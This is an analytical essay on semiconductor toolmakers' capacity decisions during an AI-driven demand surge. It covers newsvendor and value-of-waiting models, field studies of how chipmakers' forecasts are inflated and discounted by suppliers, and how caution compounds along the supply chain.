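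Training could have limited output in that period. ASML had just over 44,000 employees in April 2026 and about 45,500 in October, an increase of about 3% at most, while it planned to raise output of low-NA systems by 30% in 2027. It hopes to make up part of the difference by assembling each machine faster, which needs fewer extra people. Hiring more engineers would help only after they had learned the work, and experienced staff would have to spend time teaching them.

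ASML's statements about its suppliers are harder to reconcile. Its 2025 annual report lists Zeiss's production capacity as a limit on the number of machines it can make, but in October 2026 Fouquet said that the supply chain, including Zeiss, was not the limiting factor. Suppliers may have expanded in the meantime, perhaps with the help of ASML's loans. The annual report also lists risks that could arise, while Fouquet was describing the situation then. If he was right, ASML's output was limited by its own assembly halls and staff, the parts of the system it controls most.

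Research spending can make up for some of the missing capacity. Dassen estimated that the 30% more low-NA machines planned for 2027 would give customers about 45% more wafer capacity, because newer models process more wafers an hour. Each machine would therefore add about 12% more capacity than the average one in 2026, without any extra cleanroom space. Comparing capital spending with buybacks leaves out research, on which ASML spends far more than on buildings.

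Buybacks also have an advantage over new buildings, because ASML can stop them at any time, while stopping halfway through a new cleanroom would cost more. ASML bought about €1.4 billion of its shares in the second quarter of 2025 but only €148 million in the third (ASML, 2025). By late September it had used €5.9 billion of a €12 billion programme due to end that year, and it said it would not complete the rest.

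ASML's capital spending was €2.16 billion in 2023 and €2.07 billion in 2024 before it fell in 2025, perhaps only because large projects had finished. The Eindhoven site will open in 2029 at the earliest, so halls meant to relieve the 2027 shortage would have needed to be under construction by about 2024. At that time ASML's quarterly orders were disappointing investors, and some analysts thought chipmakers already had more tools than they needed.

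## Why waiting can pay: the economics of building before demand is certain

In 2024 ASML could afford new halls, but it could not know whether chipmakers would order enough machines to fill them in 2027. Economists analyse such decisions in two main ways. The newsvendor rule deals with how much capacity to build when a company must choose before it knows demand. Models of the value of waiting deal with when to build if the company can delay and learn more. Both assume that companies care only about average profit and are not influenced by past crashes, yet the companies in these models often build less than their customers want. Unless a source is named, the examples below use invented numbers in arbitrary units.

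### How much to build

A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are nearly worthless by night, and customers who find none left buy elsewhere. Researchers use this same simple model for stocks of goods, cash and capacity, as Van Mieghem and Rudi (2002) note in *Newsvendor Networks*.

A production slot is the space, staff and test equipment that let a toolmaker deliver one more machine a year. Suppose a slot costs 20 a year whether or not the toolmaker uses it, and each machine earns a margin of 100 before the cost of the slot. If customers who cannot get a machine go elsewhere for good, the toolmaker loses 100 for each machine it lacks a slot to build. An extra slot is then worth adding as long as the chance of using it is at least 20%. A toolmaker that adds slots up to that point will meet all demand in four years out of five,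 which means it has built for the 80th percentile of demand.

A sole supplier loses fewer orders because its customers have to wait. If it loses a quarter of its unmet orders for good and fills the rest a year late, a missing slot costs it 25 on average. A slot costing 20 pays only if the chance of using it is at least 80%, so the sole supplier builds for the 20th percentile of demand. In general, a toolmaker should build until the chance of using the next slot falls to c/(s × m), where c is the yearly cost of a slot, s is the share of unmet orders it loses for good, and m is the margin on a machine.

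The table applies this rule to a market where yearly demand is equally likely to be any number from 60 to 140 machines.

| Share of unmet orders lost for good | Lowest chance of use that justifies a slot | Slots built | Average unmet orders a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 124 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 40% | 108 | 6.4 |
| 25% | 80% | 76 | 25.6 |
| 20% | 100% | 60 | 40 |

The sole supplier in the third row leaves about a quarter of average demand unmet each year, but loses only 6.4 orders for good. Its average profit is 7,840. With 124 slots it would deliver nearly everything on time and earn 7,480, about 5% less. Customers bear most of the cost of the shortage, and they could remove it cheaply, because the larger plant would deliver 24 more machines a year on time and reduce the toolmaker's profit by only 15 for each of them.

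The toolmaker also loses a little on the orders that wait, because it is paid later. At an interest rate of 10%, a year's delay costs it about 9 of the 100. This raises the average cost of a missing slot in the example from 25 to about 32, so the toolmaker builds for the 37th percentile instead of the 20th.

Companies whose customers won't wait should also turn some away. *Capacity Management, Investment, and Hedging* (Van Mieghem, 2003) gives the example of a company that makes two disk drives, with a separate assembly line for each but shared testing equipment. Capacity for one more unit of the more expensive drive would cost $110, including $80 for testing. That unit would earn $400, but only in the one scenario out of four where demand is high, so the extra capacity would bring in $100 on average. The company therefore does best to accept a 25% chance of falling short. It should also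 build enough capacity to assemble 700,000 drives but test only 600,000, even though some assembly capacity will always be idle, because assembly lines are cheap and it does not know which drive will sell better.

### When to build

Unlike the newspaper seller, who must buy today's papers today, a toolmaker can often put off building a plant for a year. According to the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, most investments share three features to some degree: the company cannot recover the full cost if it changes its mind, it is unsure of the reward, and it has some freedom over timing. A company that builds now gives up the valuable chance to wait and learn more. The rule commonly taught in business schools, to invest when expected profits exceed the cost, ignores the value of waiting.

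Suppose a plant costs 100. Its profits from the day it opens are worth 180 if demand booms and 40 if demand collapses, and the two are equally likely. A toolmaker that builds now also earns 10 in the first year, before it knows which will happen. A toolmaker that waits a year misses the 10 but learns what demand will be before it spends anything. Both discount future money at 10% a year, so 110 next year is worth 100 today.

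If the toolmaker builds now, the plant is worth 110 on average. Adding the 10 and subtracting the cost of 100 leaves an average profit of 20. If it waits, half the time it sees a boom, builds, and gains 80. The other half it sees a bust and doesn't build, so it loses nothing. The average gain is 40 a year from now, which is worth 36.4 today. Waiting is better by 16.4, although building now would also make money on average.

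Building now breaks even when the chance of a boom is 36%, but it beats waiting only when the chance is above 74%. Between those figures, it makes sense for a toolmaker to wait even though the plant is expected to be profitable. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a similar example of a factory that cost $800. Building at once was worth $300 and waiting a year was worth $386. Building at once was the better choice only if the chance of a price rise was above 88%.

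| Chance of a boom | Build now | Wait a year | Payment in a bust that makes the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 36.4 | 32.7 |
| 60% | 34 | 43.6 | 24.1 |
| 70% | 48 | 50.9 | 9.7 |
| 80% | 62 | 58.2 | none |

The last column shows the size of a guarantee that a customer or government promises to pay in a bust, but only to a toolmaker that builds now. At even odds, a guarantee of 33 is enough to tip the choice toward building now. The guarantee need not cover the toolmaker's whole loss in a bust, which would fall from 50 to 17.

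Better evidence of demand can replace some or all of a customer's guarantee. If evidence raises the chance of a boom from 50% to 70%, the guarantee the toolmaker needs falls from 33 to about 10, and above 74% it needs none. A guarantee also lets a customer act on information that the toolmaker does not trust. A customer that is 90% sure of a boom expects a promise to pay 33 in a bust to cost it 3.3 on average. A toolmaker that thinks a boom and a bust are equally likely values the same promise at 16.4.

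An offer with no deadline works less well, because the toolmaker can wait and still collect. Suppose a government paid part of the plant's cost regardless of demand. If only toolmakers that built this year could claim the money, a payment of 16.4 would make building now as good as waiting. If they could also claim it next year, the payment would have to be 30.

The prospect of a bigger boom does little to make a toolmaker build sooner. If the plant were worth 280 in a boom instead of 180, building now would be worth 70, but waiting would be worth 81.8. The boom value would have to exceed 540 for building now to be better, because a toolmaker that waits a year still collects most of the gains. With the boom value still at 180, raising the plant's value in a bust from 40 to 73 would also make building now better. Forecasts of strong growth in AI therefore give a toolmaker little reason to build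 early if it still thinks a collapse is equally likely.

The toolmaker in this example would be cautious even if it did not mind risk. Pindyck considered a factory owner who could sell his future output in advance at the price he expected on average. That would remove the risk, but building now would still be worth $300 and waiting $386. A guarantee changes the decision because it adds money in a bust without taking any away in a boom.

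### When uncertainty never ends

A real toolmaker does not learn everything about demand in one year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, analysed a project whose value keeps moving at random, so the company always has more to learn. They found that a company with a fixed cost I should invest once the value of the project reaches

I × β/(β − 1), where β = ½ − α/σ² + √((α/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²).

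Here r is the interest rate, α is the growth rate the company expects in the project's value, and σ² is the variance of its yearly changes, a measure of how widely they swing. With an interest rate of 2%, no expected growth and a variance of 0.02 (typical swings of about 14% a year), β is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. Raising the interest rate to 5% lowers this multiple to 1.56, because future gains count for less. Expected growth raises the multiple, because the company gives up less by waiting. With growth of 1% a year and interest at 2%, the multiple is about 3.4.

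McDonald and Siegel also noted that waiting would have no value if a company could always recover its investment. The more of a plant a toolmaker can reuse for other products, the less profit it needs to expect before building.

### What makes waiting expensive

Rivals that build first can take customers from a toolmaker that waits. In the plant example, if rivals have taken a fifth of the business by the time the toolmaker opens a late plant, the plant is worth 144 in a boom instead of 180. Waiting is then worth 20, the same as building now. If rivals take more than a fifth, the toolmaker should build at once.

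McDonald and Siegel treated rivals' entry as a steady fall in the value of the project. If the company expects the value to fall by 5% a year, it should invest once the project is worth about 1.2 times its cost, instead of twice its cost. If it expects a fall of 25% a year, it should invest at 1.04 times the cost. In their model, though, the value falls at a fixed rate, whatever the company does.

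Grenadier (2000), in *Option Exercise Games*, criticised the standard models for almost entirely ignoring what competitors might do. Grenadier (2002) then modelled rivals that choose their investments in response to one another, and found that competition drastically erodes the value of waiting. Companies in that model invest when they expect to do little better than break even, because each knows that others will take the profit if it waits.

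Competition can also cause delay. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, studied two companies deciding when to enter a market where the second to enter pays less. Each has a reason to let the other go first, so both may enter much later. Toolmakers could be in a similar position if they share suppliers. The first to expand might have to pay for a supplier's new plant and worker training, while a rival that ordered later would benefit from both.

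Customers may also respond to a shortage by paying another company to develop an alternative, or by redesigning their chips to need fewer of the scarce machines. McDonald and Siegel included a yearly chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless, which affects the decision in the same way as a higher interest rate. With the 2% interest rate used earlier, a 3% yearly chance lowers the multiple from 2 to 1.56. In the plant example, the chance of losing the business during the year of waiting would have to reach 45% to cancel the advantage of waiting. A new rival to ASML's EUV systems would probably take many years to develop, so the chance in any single year is small. Repeated shortages would increase it by giving customers more reason to keep funding an alternative.

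A toolmaker that loses an order may also lose later sales, because a chipmaker that has qualified a rival's machine for a new process has a good reason to buy more of the same machine as it expands. Suppose that for each order the toolmaker loses for good, it also loses two later orders, each with a margin of 100. If it still loses only a quarter of its unmet orders, it should build for the 73rd percentile of demand under the newsvendor rule, instead of the 20th. Service income matters less for a sole supplier, because customers who wait will still need maintenance once their machines arrive.

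### A sole supplier and toolmakers with rivals

ASML has less to lose from waiting than Applied Materials, Lam Research or Tokyo Electron, because its EUV customers have no other supplier. It loses only a small share of the EUV orders it can't fill on time, so under the newsvendor rule it should plan for a low percentile of demand. The others lose a larger share and should plan for a higher percentile. But even toolmakers with rivals keep many customers through a short delay, because qualifying another company's machine takes time. They are most at risk when a chipmaker is choosing machines for its next process.

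A monopoly can also limit capacity because selling more machines lowers the price of all of them. Suppose chipmakers will buy 100 machines a year at 200 each, or 110 at 190. A sole supplier that sells 110 takes in 20,900 instead of 20,000, so each of the 10 extra machines adds only 90 to its revenue. If four toolmakers share the market equally and one of them sells the extra 10, it sells 35 machines at 190 instead of 25 at 200. Each extra machine then adds 165 to its revenue, because its three rivals bear most of the loss from the lower price. If a machine costs 120 to make, including its slot, the toolmaker with rivals would expand and the sole supplier would not.

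This effect is weak during a shortage. When customers are queuing, a sole supplier can sell more machines at the current price, so each extra machine brings in the full 200. Holding back output would pay only if the supplier also raised its prices until the queue disappeared. A long queue for EUV systems therefore suggests that ASML is not using its monopoly this way, though it can still make customers wait at little cost to itself.

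Van Mieghem describes the textbook case in which a dominant company overbuilds to convince potential competitors that it can produce cheaply and that entering the market would be unprofitable. ASML has little need to do this for EUV, because the cost of entry already protects it. In work on antitrust, Pindyck argues that losing the chance to wait is itself a cost of entering a market, as real as the cost of a machine or a factory. A company thinking of building EUV systems would have to commit itself while future AI demand was still unclear, so the uncertainty that makes ASML cautious also discourages potential competitors.

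### Building in stages

A toolmaker can put up the shell of a building first and add equipment and staff later, so it does not have to commit to the whole project at once. Each stage lets it carry out the next without obliging it to. As Pindyck describes it, *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1987) considers a company that can pause and resume construction at no cost but can spend only so much at a time. The company should keep building as long as the finished plant would be worth more than a threshold, which falls as the remaining cost falls. It may therefore be right to finish a half-built plant in a market where it would not start a new one.

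Suppose the shell accounts for 20 of the plant's cost of 100. If a toolmaker has no shell and waits until a boom is clear to start building, suppose it opens so late that its plant is worth only 140. Waiting without a shell is then worth 18.2, and building the whole plant now is worth 20. Building the shell now and finishing the plant only in a boom is worth the most, at 25.5. In a bust, the toolmaker loses 20 if it has built only the shell, compared with 50 if it has built the whole plant.

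Building the shell early is worthwhile only if opening sooner makes the plant more valuable. If a toolmaker starting from bare ground lost nothing by opening later, waiting would again be worth 36.4, and building a shell would be a mistake. If the chance of a boom is 50%, every 10 spent on the shell must add at least 12 to the plant's value in a boom. If the chance is 70%, adding less than 6 is enough.

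By the same reasoning, a toolmaker should first take the steps that are slow and cheap, and leave the quick or expensive ones until later. Land and permits usually belong in the first group. According to Pindyck, oil companies did something similar in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. They paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them, because the right to drill had become more valuable even as drilling became less attractive.

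Trained staff are a harder case, because they take a long time to train and are expensive to keep. If a toolmaker has enough floor space but too few engineers, as ASML apparently did in July 2026, adding an empty building shell will not speed up deliveries. ASML could have prepared for a larger surge by training some engineers early and employing them in field service until it needed them for assembly.

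Long construction times can lead a company either to build earlier or to wait. If demand is growing and uncertain, Van Mieghem notes, a company can protect itself against shortages by expanding earlier or in larger steps. In Majd and Pindyck's model, however, slower construction raises the expected value a plant needs before the company proceeds, because more can go wrong before it opens. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much the company would lose in a shortage. A power company that has to meet demand must build early, while a company whose customers will wait can hold off until demand is more certain. By that reasoning, long construction times should make a sole supplier more cautious than a toolmaker that would lose its customers.

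### Where the models fail

The newsvendor rule, as applied here, covers one year at a time and assumes that late orders will find free slots the next year. That is reasonable for a brief peak. But if demand grows every year, a machine delayed from 2027 takes a slot in 2028 and pushes another order into 2029. The queue lengthens until some customers give up, so the toolmaker eventually loses far more than a quarter of its unmet orders. The rule therefore doesn't justify a sole supplier planning for the 20th percentile of demand year after year in a growing market.

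The value-of-waiting models have a similar problem with very fast growth. McDonald and Siegel's formula works only if the company expects the project's value to grow more slowly than the interest rate. If it grew faster, Pindyck points out, the company would always do better to wait, so it would never invest. That result makes no sense for a takeoff-scale surge, and it arises because the formula treats the profit lost by waiting as a fixed fraction of the project's value. In a real surge, a new plant would be full from its first day, and the profit lost by waiting could be very large. In the plant example, a first-year profit of 27 instead of 10 is enough to make building now the better choice.

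The models also assume that the toolmaker observes demand but does not influence it. In practice, chipmakers may not plan a factory if they cannot get tools for it, and AI developers may not plan for chips that nobody can make. Pindyck describes a similar trap in developing countries, where companies will not invest until they trust the government's economic reforms, but the reforms cannot succeed unless companies invest. Toolmakers and chipmakers could likewise wait for each other, each behaving sensibly, while a shortage lasts longer than either would like.

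When Pindyck reviewed the field in 1990, there was little evidence that companies behave as the models predict. He wrote that the theory showed that greater uncertainty should reduce investment, but not by how much. The probabilities and values that matter are also hard to observe from outside a company, so an observer can explain almost any delay by assuming a slightly higher chance of a bust. The thresholds of 36% and 74% in the plant example therefore illustrate the reasoning but cannot show whether a particular toolmaker waited too long.

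The plant example also assumes that after a year of waiting, the toolmaker knows what demand will be. If it learned nothing in that year, building now would be better, because waiting would be worth only 9.1, compared with 20 for building now. Waiting is better only if next year's news correctly distinguishes a boom from a bust at least 74% of the time. Much of that news is what the toolmaker's customers say they intend to buy.

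## How toolmakers treat customers' forecasts: field studies and experiments

A chipmaker that forecasts too few machines may have to wait for the rest, but it can usually drop extra ones at little cost. So when machines are scarce, each chipmaker has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang called this the rationing game in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997). They used it to help explain the "bullwhip effect", in which orders swing more widely at each step from shops to factories to the factories' suppliers.

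Suppose a toolmaker can build 100 machines a year and two chipmakers need 60 each. The toolmaker divides its output in proportion to what each customer requests. If both ask for 60, each gets 50. If one asks for 90 and the other still asks for 60, the one that exaggerated gets all 60 it needs and the honest one gets 40. Next year the honest chipmaker also asks for 90, and each gets 50 again, but the toolmaker now has requests for 180 machines when its customers need 120.

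A toolmaker that suspects this will plan for less than its customers request. If it cuts every request by a third, it reduces the two requests for 90 to the 60 that each customer really needs. But it also cuts an honest request for 60 to 40, so honest customers have to exaggerate too. The cut is accurate only if the toolmaker knows how much its customers inflate their orders. They inflate more when they fear a shortage, which is also when the toolmaker most needs to know what they want. If the two chipmakers really need 90 machines each, a toolmaker that cuts their requests by a third will plan for 120 machines instead of 180.

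*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) surveys earlier cases of the same trouble in other industries. Motorola's customers ordered too many mobile phones before Christmas 1994 because they feared a shortage. Computer makers often built only a fraction of what their distributors forecast. Boeing's suppliers doubted its forecast of strong growth in 1997 and then could not fill its large orders, but a year later the Asian financial crisis made their caution seem justified.

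### One toolmaker's order records

Cohen and colleagues studied the orders that a major chipmaker placed with one of the largest toolmakers over 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker told the toolmaker how many machines it planned to buy in each of the next seven quarters. It also updated its soft orders, each for a specific machine with a requested delivery date, in a shared online system. Of 143 soft orders, the chipmaker cancelled 43 and changed the delivery dates of another 76. Only 24, or 17%, became firm orders with no change of date.

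The toolmaker needed an average of four and a half months to build a machine, but customers in the industry often wanted delivery within three, so waiting for a signed order before building would often make it late. But if it started earlier, the chipmaker might cancel, or might not yet want the finished machine.

The researchers worked backwards from the toolmaker's behaviour to the costs that would make it rational. Let g be the cost to the toolmaker of each month a machine is late, h the cost of each month a finished machine sits waiting, c the cost of each month spent on an order that the customer later cancels, and p the chance of cancellation. After rearranging, their condition for the best starting date T is

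F(T) = [h + c × p/(1 − p) × (1 − G(T))] / (g + h).

F(T) is the chance that a machine started at T will be late, and G(T) is the chance that the customer has made its final decision by T. This is the newsvendor rule applied to time instead of quantity. The more idle or cancelled machines cost relative to late ones, the more lateness the toolmaker should accept.

Cohen and colleagues estimated a holding cost of 3.03 and a cancellation cost of 2.11, relative to a lateness cost of 1. The toolmaker therefore behaved as if holding a finished machine for a month cost as much as delivering one three months late. Even if customers never cancelled, those costs would lead it to choose a starting date with a 75% chance of late delivery. With a 30% cancellation rate, and an even chance that the customer had already made up its mind, the chance of late delivery would be about 86%.

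Most of the delays were short, averaging an estimated 0.34 months, or about ten days. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the toolmaker largely ignored the chipmaker's forecasts, but distrust is only one possible reason for this. Once the chipmaker had settled on a machine, it usually bought that type from a single supplier, so a late delivery might hurt the toolmaker's chances of winning the next contract but would not lose it the current sale. ASML can likewise deliver EUV machines late without losing sales, because its customers have no other supplier.

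The cost estimates also depend on how many cancellations the toolmaker expected. The researchers used the actual cancellation rate of 30%. If the toolmaker had expected the chipmaker to cancel half its soft orders, the same starting dates would imply that a cancellation cost about 0.9 times as much as lateness, instead of 2.1 times. The two-to-one ratio could therefore reflect a high cost of cancellation, a pessimistic view of the customer, or both.

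The study has other limits. The toolmaker had not recorded when it started each machine, so the researchers inferred those dates from delivery dates and estimated production times. Their model explained 40% of the variation in when the toolmaker finished machines. They also assumed that costs rise steadily with time, although a toolmaker pays for many parts as soon as it starts a machine. The estimates come from one pair of companies near the top of a boom, and the chipmaker was the toolmaker's largest customer and had priority in its production schedule.

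Cohen and colleagues then used the model to see what would make the toolmaker start sooner. Doubling its cost of lateness, for example through a penalty, would cut the average delay by 0.15 months. Halving its holding cost would cut the delay by 0.1 months, halving its cancellation cost would cut it by 0.03, and halving both would cut it by 0.15. None of these changes would eliminate the delay, because the toolmaker was balancing three costs and each change affected only one or two of them.

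These results concern when to start building a single machine, which is a smaller decision than whether to build a cleanroom. The capacity decision is easier in one respect, because the toolmaker can plan for the total number of orders without knowing which customers will cancel. If 100 customers each have a 70% chance of going through with an order, and they decide independently, the toolmaker can expect about 70 orders and will usually get between 61 and 79. But when chip demand collapses, many chipmakers cancel at the same time, and a toolmaker that built for 70 orders may receive 20.

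### Late deliveries and inflated orders

The same four researchers next tested whether toolmakers give worse service to customers whose forecasts are unreliable. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) collected 3,031 orders that one chipmaker, probably the one in their earlier study, placed with 78 toolmakers.

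| | Cohen and colleagues | Terwiesch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers | 1 | 78 |
| Orders | 143 | 3,031 |
| Period | 18 months from January 1999 | September 1999 to July 2001 |
| Share of soft orders that became firm | 70% | 53% |
| What the researchers estimated | The toolmaker's relative costs of starting early and late | Links between forecast changes, cancellations and late deliveries |

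The chipmaker had much to lose if a machine arrived late. Terwiesch and colleagues cite industry estimates that each hour's delay in installing a factory's capacity cost more than $100,000. If one missing machine held up the whole factory for ten days, the loss would be at least $24 million. Storing a machine for those ten days would cost a toolmaker about $4,000, given the study's average machine price of $1.4 million and 10% interest. So the chipmaker might well prefer to forecast too many machines. It was also the most important buyer in the industry, and usually signed a firm order only three to six months before delivery.

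Terwiesch and colleagues used one statistical model to estimate the chance that the chipmaker would cancel a soft order, and another to estimate how long toolmakers took to deliver after it signed. They controlled for the machine's price, whether it used new technology, the type and location of the factory, the state of the market and the lead time the chipmaker requested. They also allowed for congestion, since a long wait for one machine often means a long wait for the next.

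Toolmakers took longer to deliver a machine if the chipmaker had changed the delivery date before signing the order, or had recently changed the dates of its other orders with them. Each month of either kind of change lowered the rate at which toolmakers delivered outstanding orders by about 3%. Delivery dates moved by an average of 3.76 months per order, counting changes in both directions, and one order's date moved by more than 51 months.

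Cancellations had a larger effect, especially when the industry's new orders exceeded its shipments. In such an upturn, a rise of ten percentage points in the chipmaker's recent cancellation rate lowered a toolmaker's delivery rate by about 25%, compared with about 5% when orders were weaker. This makes sense if toolmakers with full factories give their production slots to more dependable customers.

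The direction of these effects is clearer than their size, because the paper's figures cannot all describe the same effect. In one place it reports that an extra percentage point of cancellations adds 1.59 days to the delivery time. In another it reports that the same change adds between 19.5 and 91.2 days in an upturn, depending on how often the chipmaker already cancels.

The researchers also found that late deliveries made later cancellations more likely. They report that a week of lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points, but their model implies a much smaller effect. Its coefficient of 0.190 corresponds to an increase of about 21% in the odds of cancellation, or about five percentage points from the average cancellation rate of 47%. They also appear to have measured lateness in months, so the increase would be for a month's delay, not a week's.

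Terwiesch and colleagues interpret these results as tit for tat, with toolmakers delaying orders from unreliable customers and the chipmaker inflating its forecasts to unreliable toolmakers. But neither side needs to be punishing the other. A toolmaker may reasonably expect a customer that often cancels to do so again, and put its orders at the back of the queue. A chipmaker that has received machines late may exaggerate its next forecast to protect itself, or may no longer need the machines by the time they are ready. Either way, customers exaggerate their forecasts and toolmakers discount them, and each gives the other more reason to do so.

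The 47% cancellation rate also overstates how much chipmakers deliberately inflated their forecasts. The data end in July 2001, after the crash had begun, and a chipmaker that honestly wanted more machines in early 2000 had good reason to cancel some of them a year later. An honest mistake costs the toolmaker as much as a dishonest forecast. A cancellation fee can discourage a chipmaker from ordering machines it doesn't expect to need, but it can't help the chipmaker foresee a crash.

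Toolmakers took some account of forecasts, even from a chipmaker that cancelled almost half its soft orders. The chipmaker's record of changes affected their deliveries, which would not have happened if they had always waited for a signature and then treated every order alike. They seem to have given more weight to forecasts that had proved reliable.

### What people do in experiments

Economic theory predicts less trust than this. Özalp Özer, Yanchong Zheng and Kay-Yut Chen tested that prediction in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (2011). In their experiments, one player acted as a manufacturer with private information about demand, and another as its supplier, who chose how much capacity to build. The manufacturer could send the supplier any forecast at no cost, and the supplier could not check it.

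In the experiments, manufacturers' forecasts contained useful information and suppliers used it, even when the players had no reputation to protect and no contract to enforce honesty. Suppliers trusted the forecasts, but not completely. The standard model, in which both players care only about money, predicts that suppliers will ignore forecasts, because a manufacturer that expects low demand would still like its supplier to build plenty of capacity and so would send the same high forecast as one that expects high demand. The researchers explained the results by adding other motives to the model, such as a dislike of deceiving people.

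People also inflate their orders less than theory predicts when supply is rationed. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Capacity Allocation Games with the Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2012), Yefen Chen, Xuanming Su and Xiaobo Zhao had pairs of players order from a supplier that divided scarce goods in proportion to their orders. In the example of the two chipmakers, one that wants 60 machines and receives 50 can always gain by asking for a little more, so in theory orders should rise without limit. The players inflated their orders much less, though they came closer to the prediction with practice.

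That effect of practice is a reason to doubt that the experiments fully apply to billion-euro orders. People who forecast a chipmaker's equipment needs have usually done so many times, and they stand to lose far more than a laboratory player. They may also feel less responsible for an exaggeration than someone who sends a false number to another person. At the chipmaker that Cohen and colleagues studied, individual factories prepared the forecasts. Each factory would suffer if its machines came late, but the whole company shared the damage to its reputation from exaggerated forecasts.

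Chipmakers and toolmakers deal with each other for decades, but many players in experiments never meet again. In the thesis *Sharing forecast information in a supply chain*, Ren (2003), one of the four researchers behind the field studies, found that a long relationship can make honest forecasts worthwhile because each side can judge the other's record and punish dishonesty. Honesty is more likely when the industry is stable, companies value the relationship, and suppliers can easily detect exaggeration.

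The AI boom meets only some of these conditions. A few chipmakers buy most of the advanced machines and expect to need the same toolmakers for years, so both sides have reason to value the relationship. But the industry is far from stable, and exaggeration is hard to detect in a shortage. A chipmaker that forecasts 60 machines when it needs 50 may find a use for all 60 while chip demand keeps beating expectations. The toolmaker would then see a record of accurate forecasts and discover the exaggeration only when demand slowed.

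The experiments therefore make it plausible that toolmakers partly trust customers' forecasts, but they can't show how much a toolmaker should discount a particular one. If each company along the supply chain applies a discount it considers modest, the combined discount can be very large by the time the forecast reaches the toolmaker.

### How caution compounds

Suppose a cloud company tells a chip designer that it will need twice as many AI chips next year, and means it. The designer doubts this, plans for growth of only 70%, and tells its chipmaker to expect the same. The chipmaker plans for 70% of that growth, or 49%. The toolmaker is told 49% and plans for 34%. If demand for machines doubled from 100 to 200, the toolmaker would be ready to build only 134. A parts supplier that applied the same discount would plan for growth of 24%.

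The table assumes that buyers correctly forecast that demand will double every year for three years, and that three companies in a row discount the growth each time. After three years, demand is eight times its starting level.

| Share of the growth it hears that each company plans for | Toolmaker's planned yearly growth | Toolmaker's capacity after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 5.2 |
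| 80% | 51% | 3.5 |
| 70% | 34% | 2.4 |
| 53% | 15% | 1.5 |

The shares in the last two rows match the proportions of soft orders that became firm in the two field studies. They give a sense of scale, but the studies measured only the link between chipmaker and toolmaker. Toolmakers also would not keep applying the same discount for three years if their customers' forecasts kept coming true.

A discount does no harm if it only removes exaggeration. If each of the three buyers in the chain inflated the growth it reported by 43%, a 30% discount at each step would leave the toolmaker with the right figure. If only the cloud company exaggerated, it would have to forecast growth of 292% for the toolmaker to plan for 100% after the same discounts. Discounting does harm when the forecasts are already cautious. Suppose a chip designer lowers its orders because AI spending might collapse. If the chipmaker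 and then the toolmaker lower their own orders for the same reason, the three companies count the same risk three times.

A toolmaker can avoid some of this by looking past its customers to the final buyers. Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) lists cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure among the indicators the company tracks. A toolmaker that heard the cloud company's forecast directly and discounted it once would plan for growth of 70% instead of 34%. It would still have to judge how many chips that spending would buy, and how many new machines chipmakers would need to make them. Even if it predicted demand for chips correctly, it could be left without buyers for its machines if chipmakers chose not to expand.

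### Whether eight-quarter forecasts are better

Applied Materials said in August 2026 that its largest customers were giving it longer-term commitments and regularly updated forecasts for the next eight quarters. Some conversations with customers extended to 2030. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told Nikkei Asia that the largest customers also give a general indication of demand about three years ahead, according to Barchart. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, called eight quarters of visibility unheard of in his nearly 30 years of following the industry, according to 余 (2026), *美光等大廠掀WFE超級周期！半導體設備商能見度長達兩年 瑞銀上修營收展望*.

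Toolmakers had already received forecasts of almost this length. The chipmaker in the field studies shared seven quarters of planned purchases in 1999, and Terwiesch and colleagues describe forecasts of 24 months or longer. The chipmaker later canceled almost half of its soft orders. Long forecasts may now be more common or more detailed, but length alone doesn't make a forecast more reliable. A forecast covering the eight quarters from the end of 2000 would have spanned the entire crash in which tool sales fell by 59%.

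A longer forecast is useful only if it reaches far enough for the decision being made. Eight quarters from August 2026 end in the middle of 2028, which is long enough to order parts and train assembly staff but probably too short to justify a hall that takes three years to open. Customers also know least about the later quarters, which matter most for new buildings. They can revise a longer forecast more often, and Terwiesch and colleagues found that such changes made toolmakers slower to deliver.

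Even honest forecasts may be of little use if chipmakers can't see a crash coming. In the earlier example of the plant that cost 100, a toolmaker that thought a boom and a bust equally likely would build at once only if it came to think a boom more than 74% likely. Suppose customers always forecast a boom when one is coming, but sometimes also forecast one before a bust. Their forecast of a boom would then persuade the toolmaker to build at once only if they made that mistake before no more than about 35% of busts. If customers are optimistic before most busts, as many were in 2000, their forecasts should hardly change the toolmaker's decision, however long or sincere they are.

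Forecasts from several customers can also add up to more than the market needs without anyone exaggerating. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could each plan to win 40% of the market for AI memory and forecast the machines they would need. Each forecast might be reasonable, but together they would cover 120% of the market. The chipmakers can't see one another's orders, but a toolmaker sees all three companies' plans and can compare them with an estimate of total demand.

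Toolmakers can check some of what their customers tell them. In August, Applied Materials reported that most factories making the most advanced logic and DRAM chips were running at full capacity, and that customers had announced more than ten new factory projects in a single quarter. It also had more than 37,000 process chambers in customers' factories connected to its monitoring software. The company sells the software to improve output and yield (the share of chips that work), but the data could also help it see whether a customer that asks for more machines is using the ones it has. The toolmakers in the 1999–2001 data could not observe the chipmaker's real needs. These checks are a better guide to present demand than to demand in 2028, because a factory that is full today can be half empty two years later.

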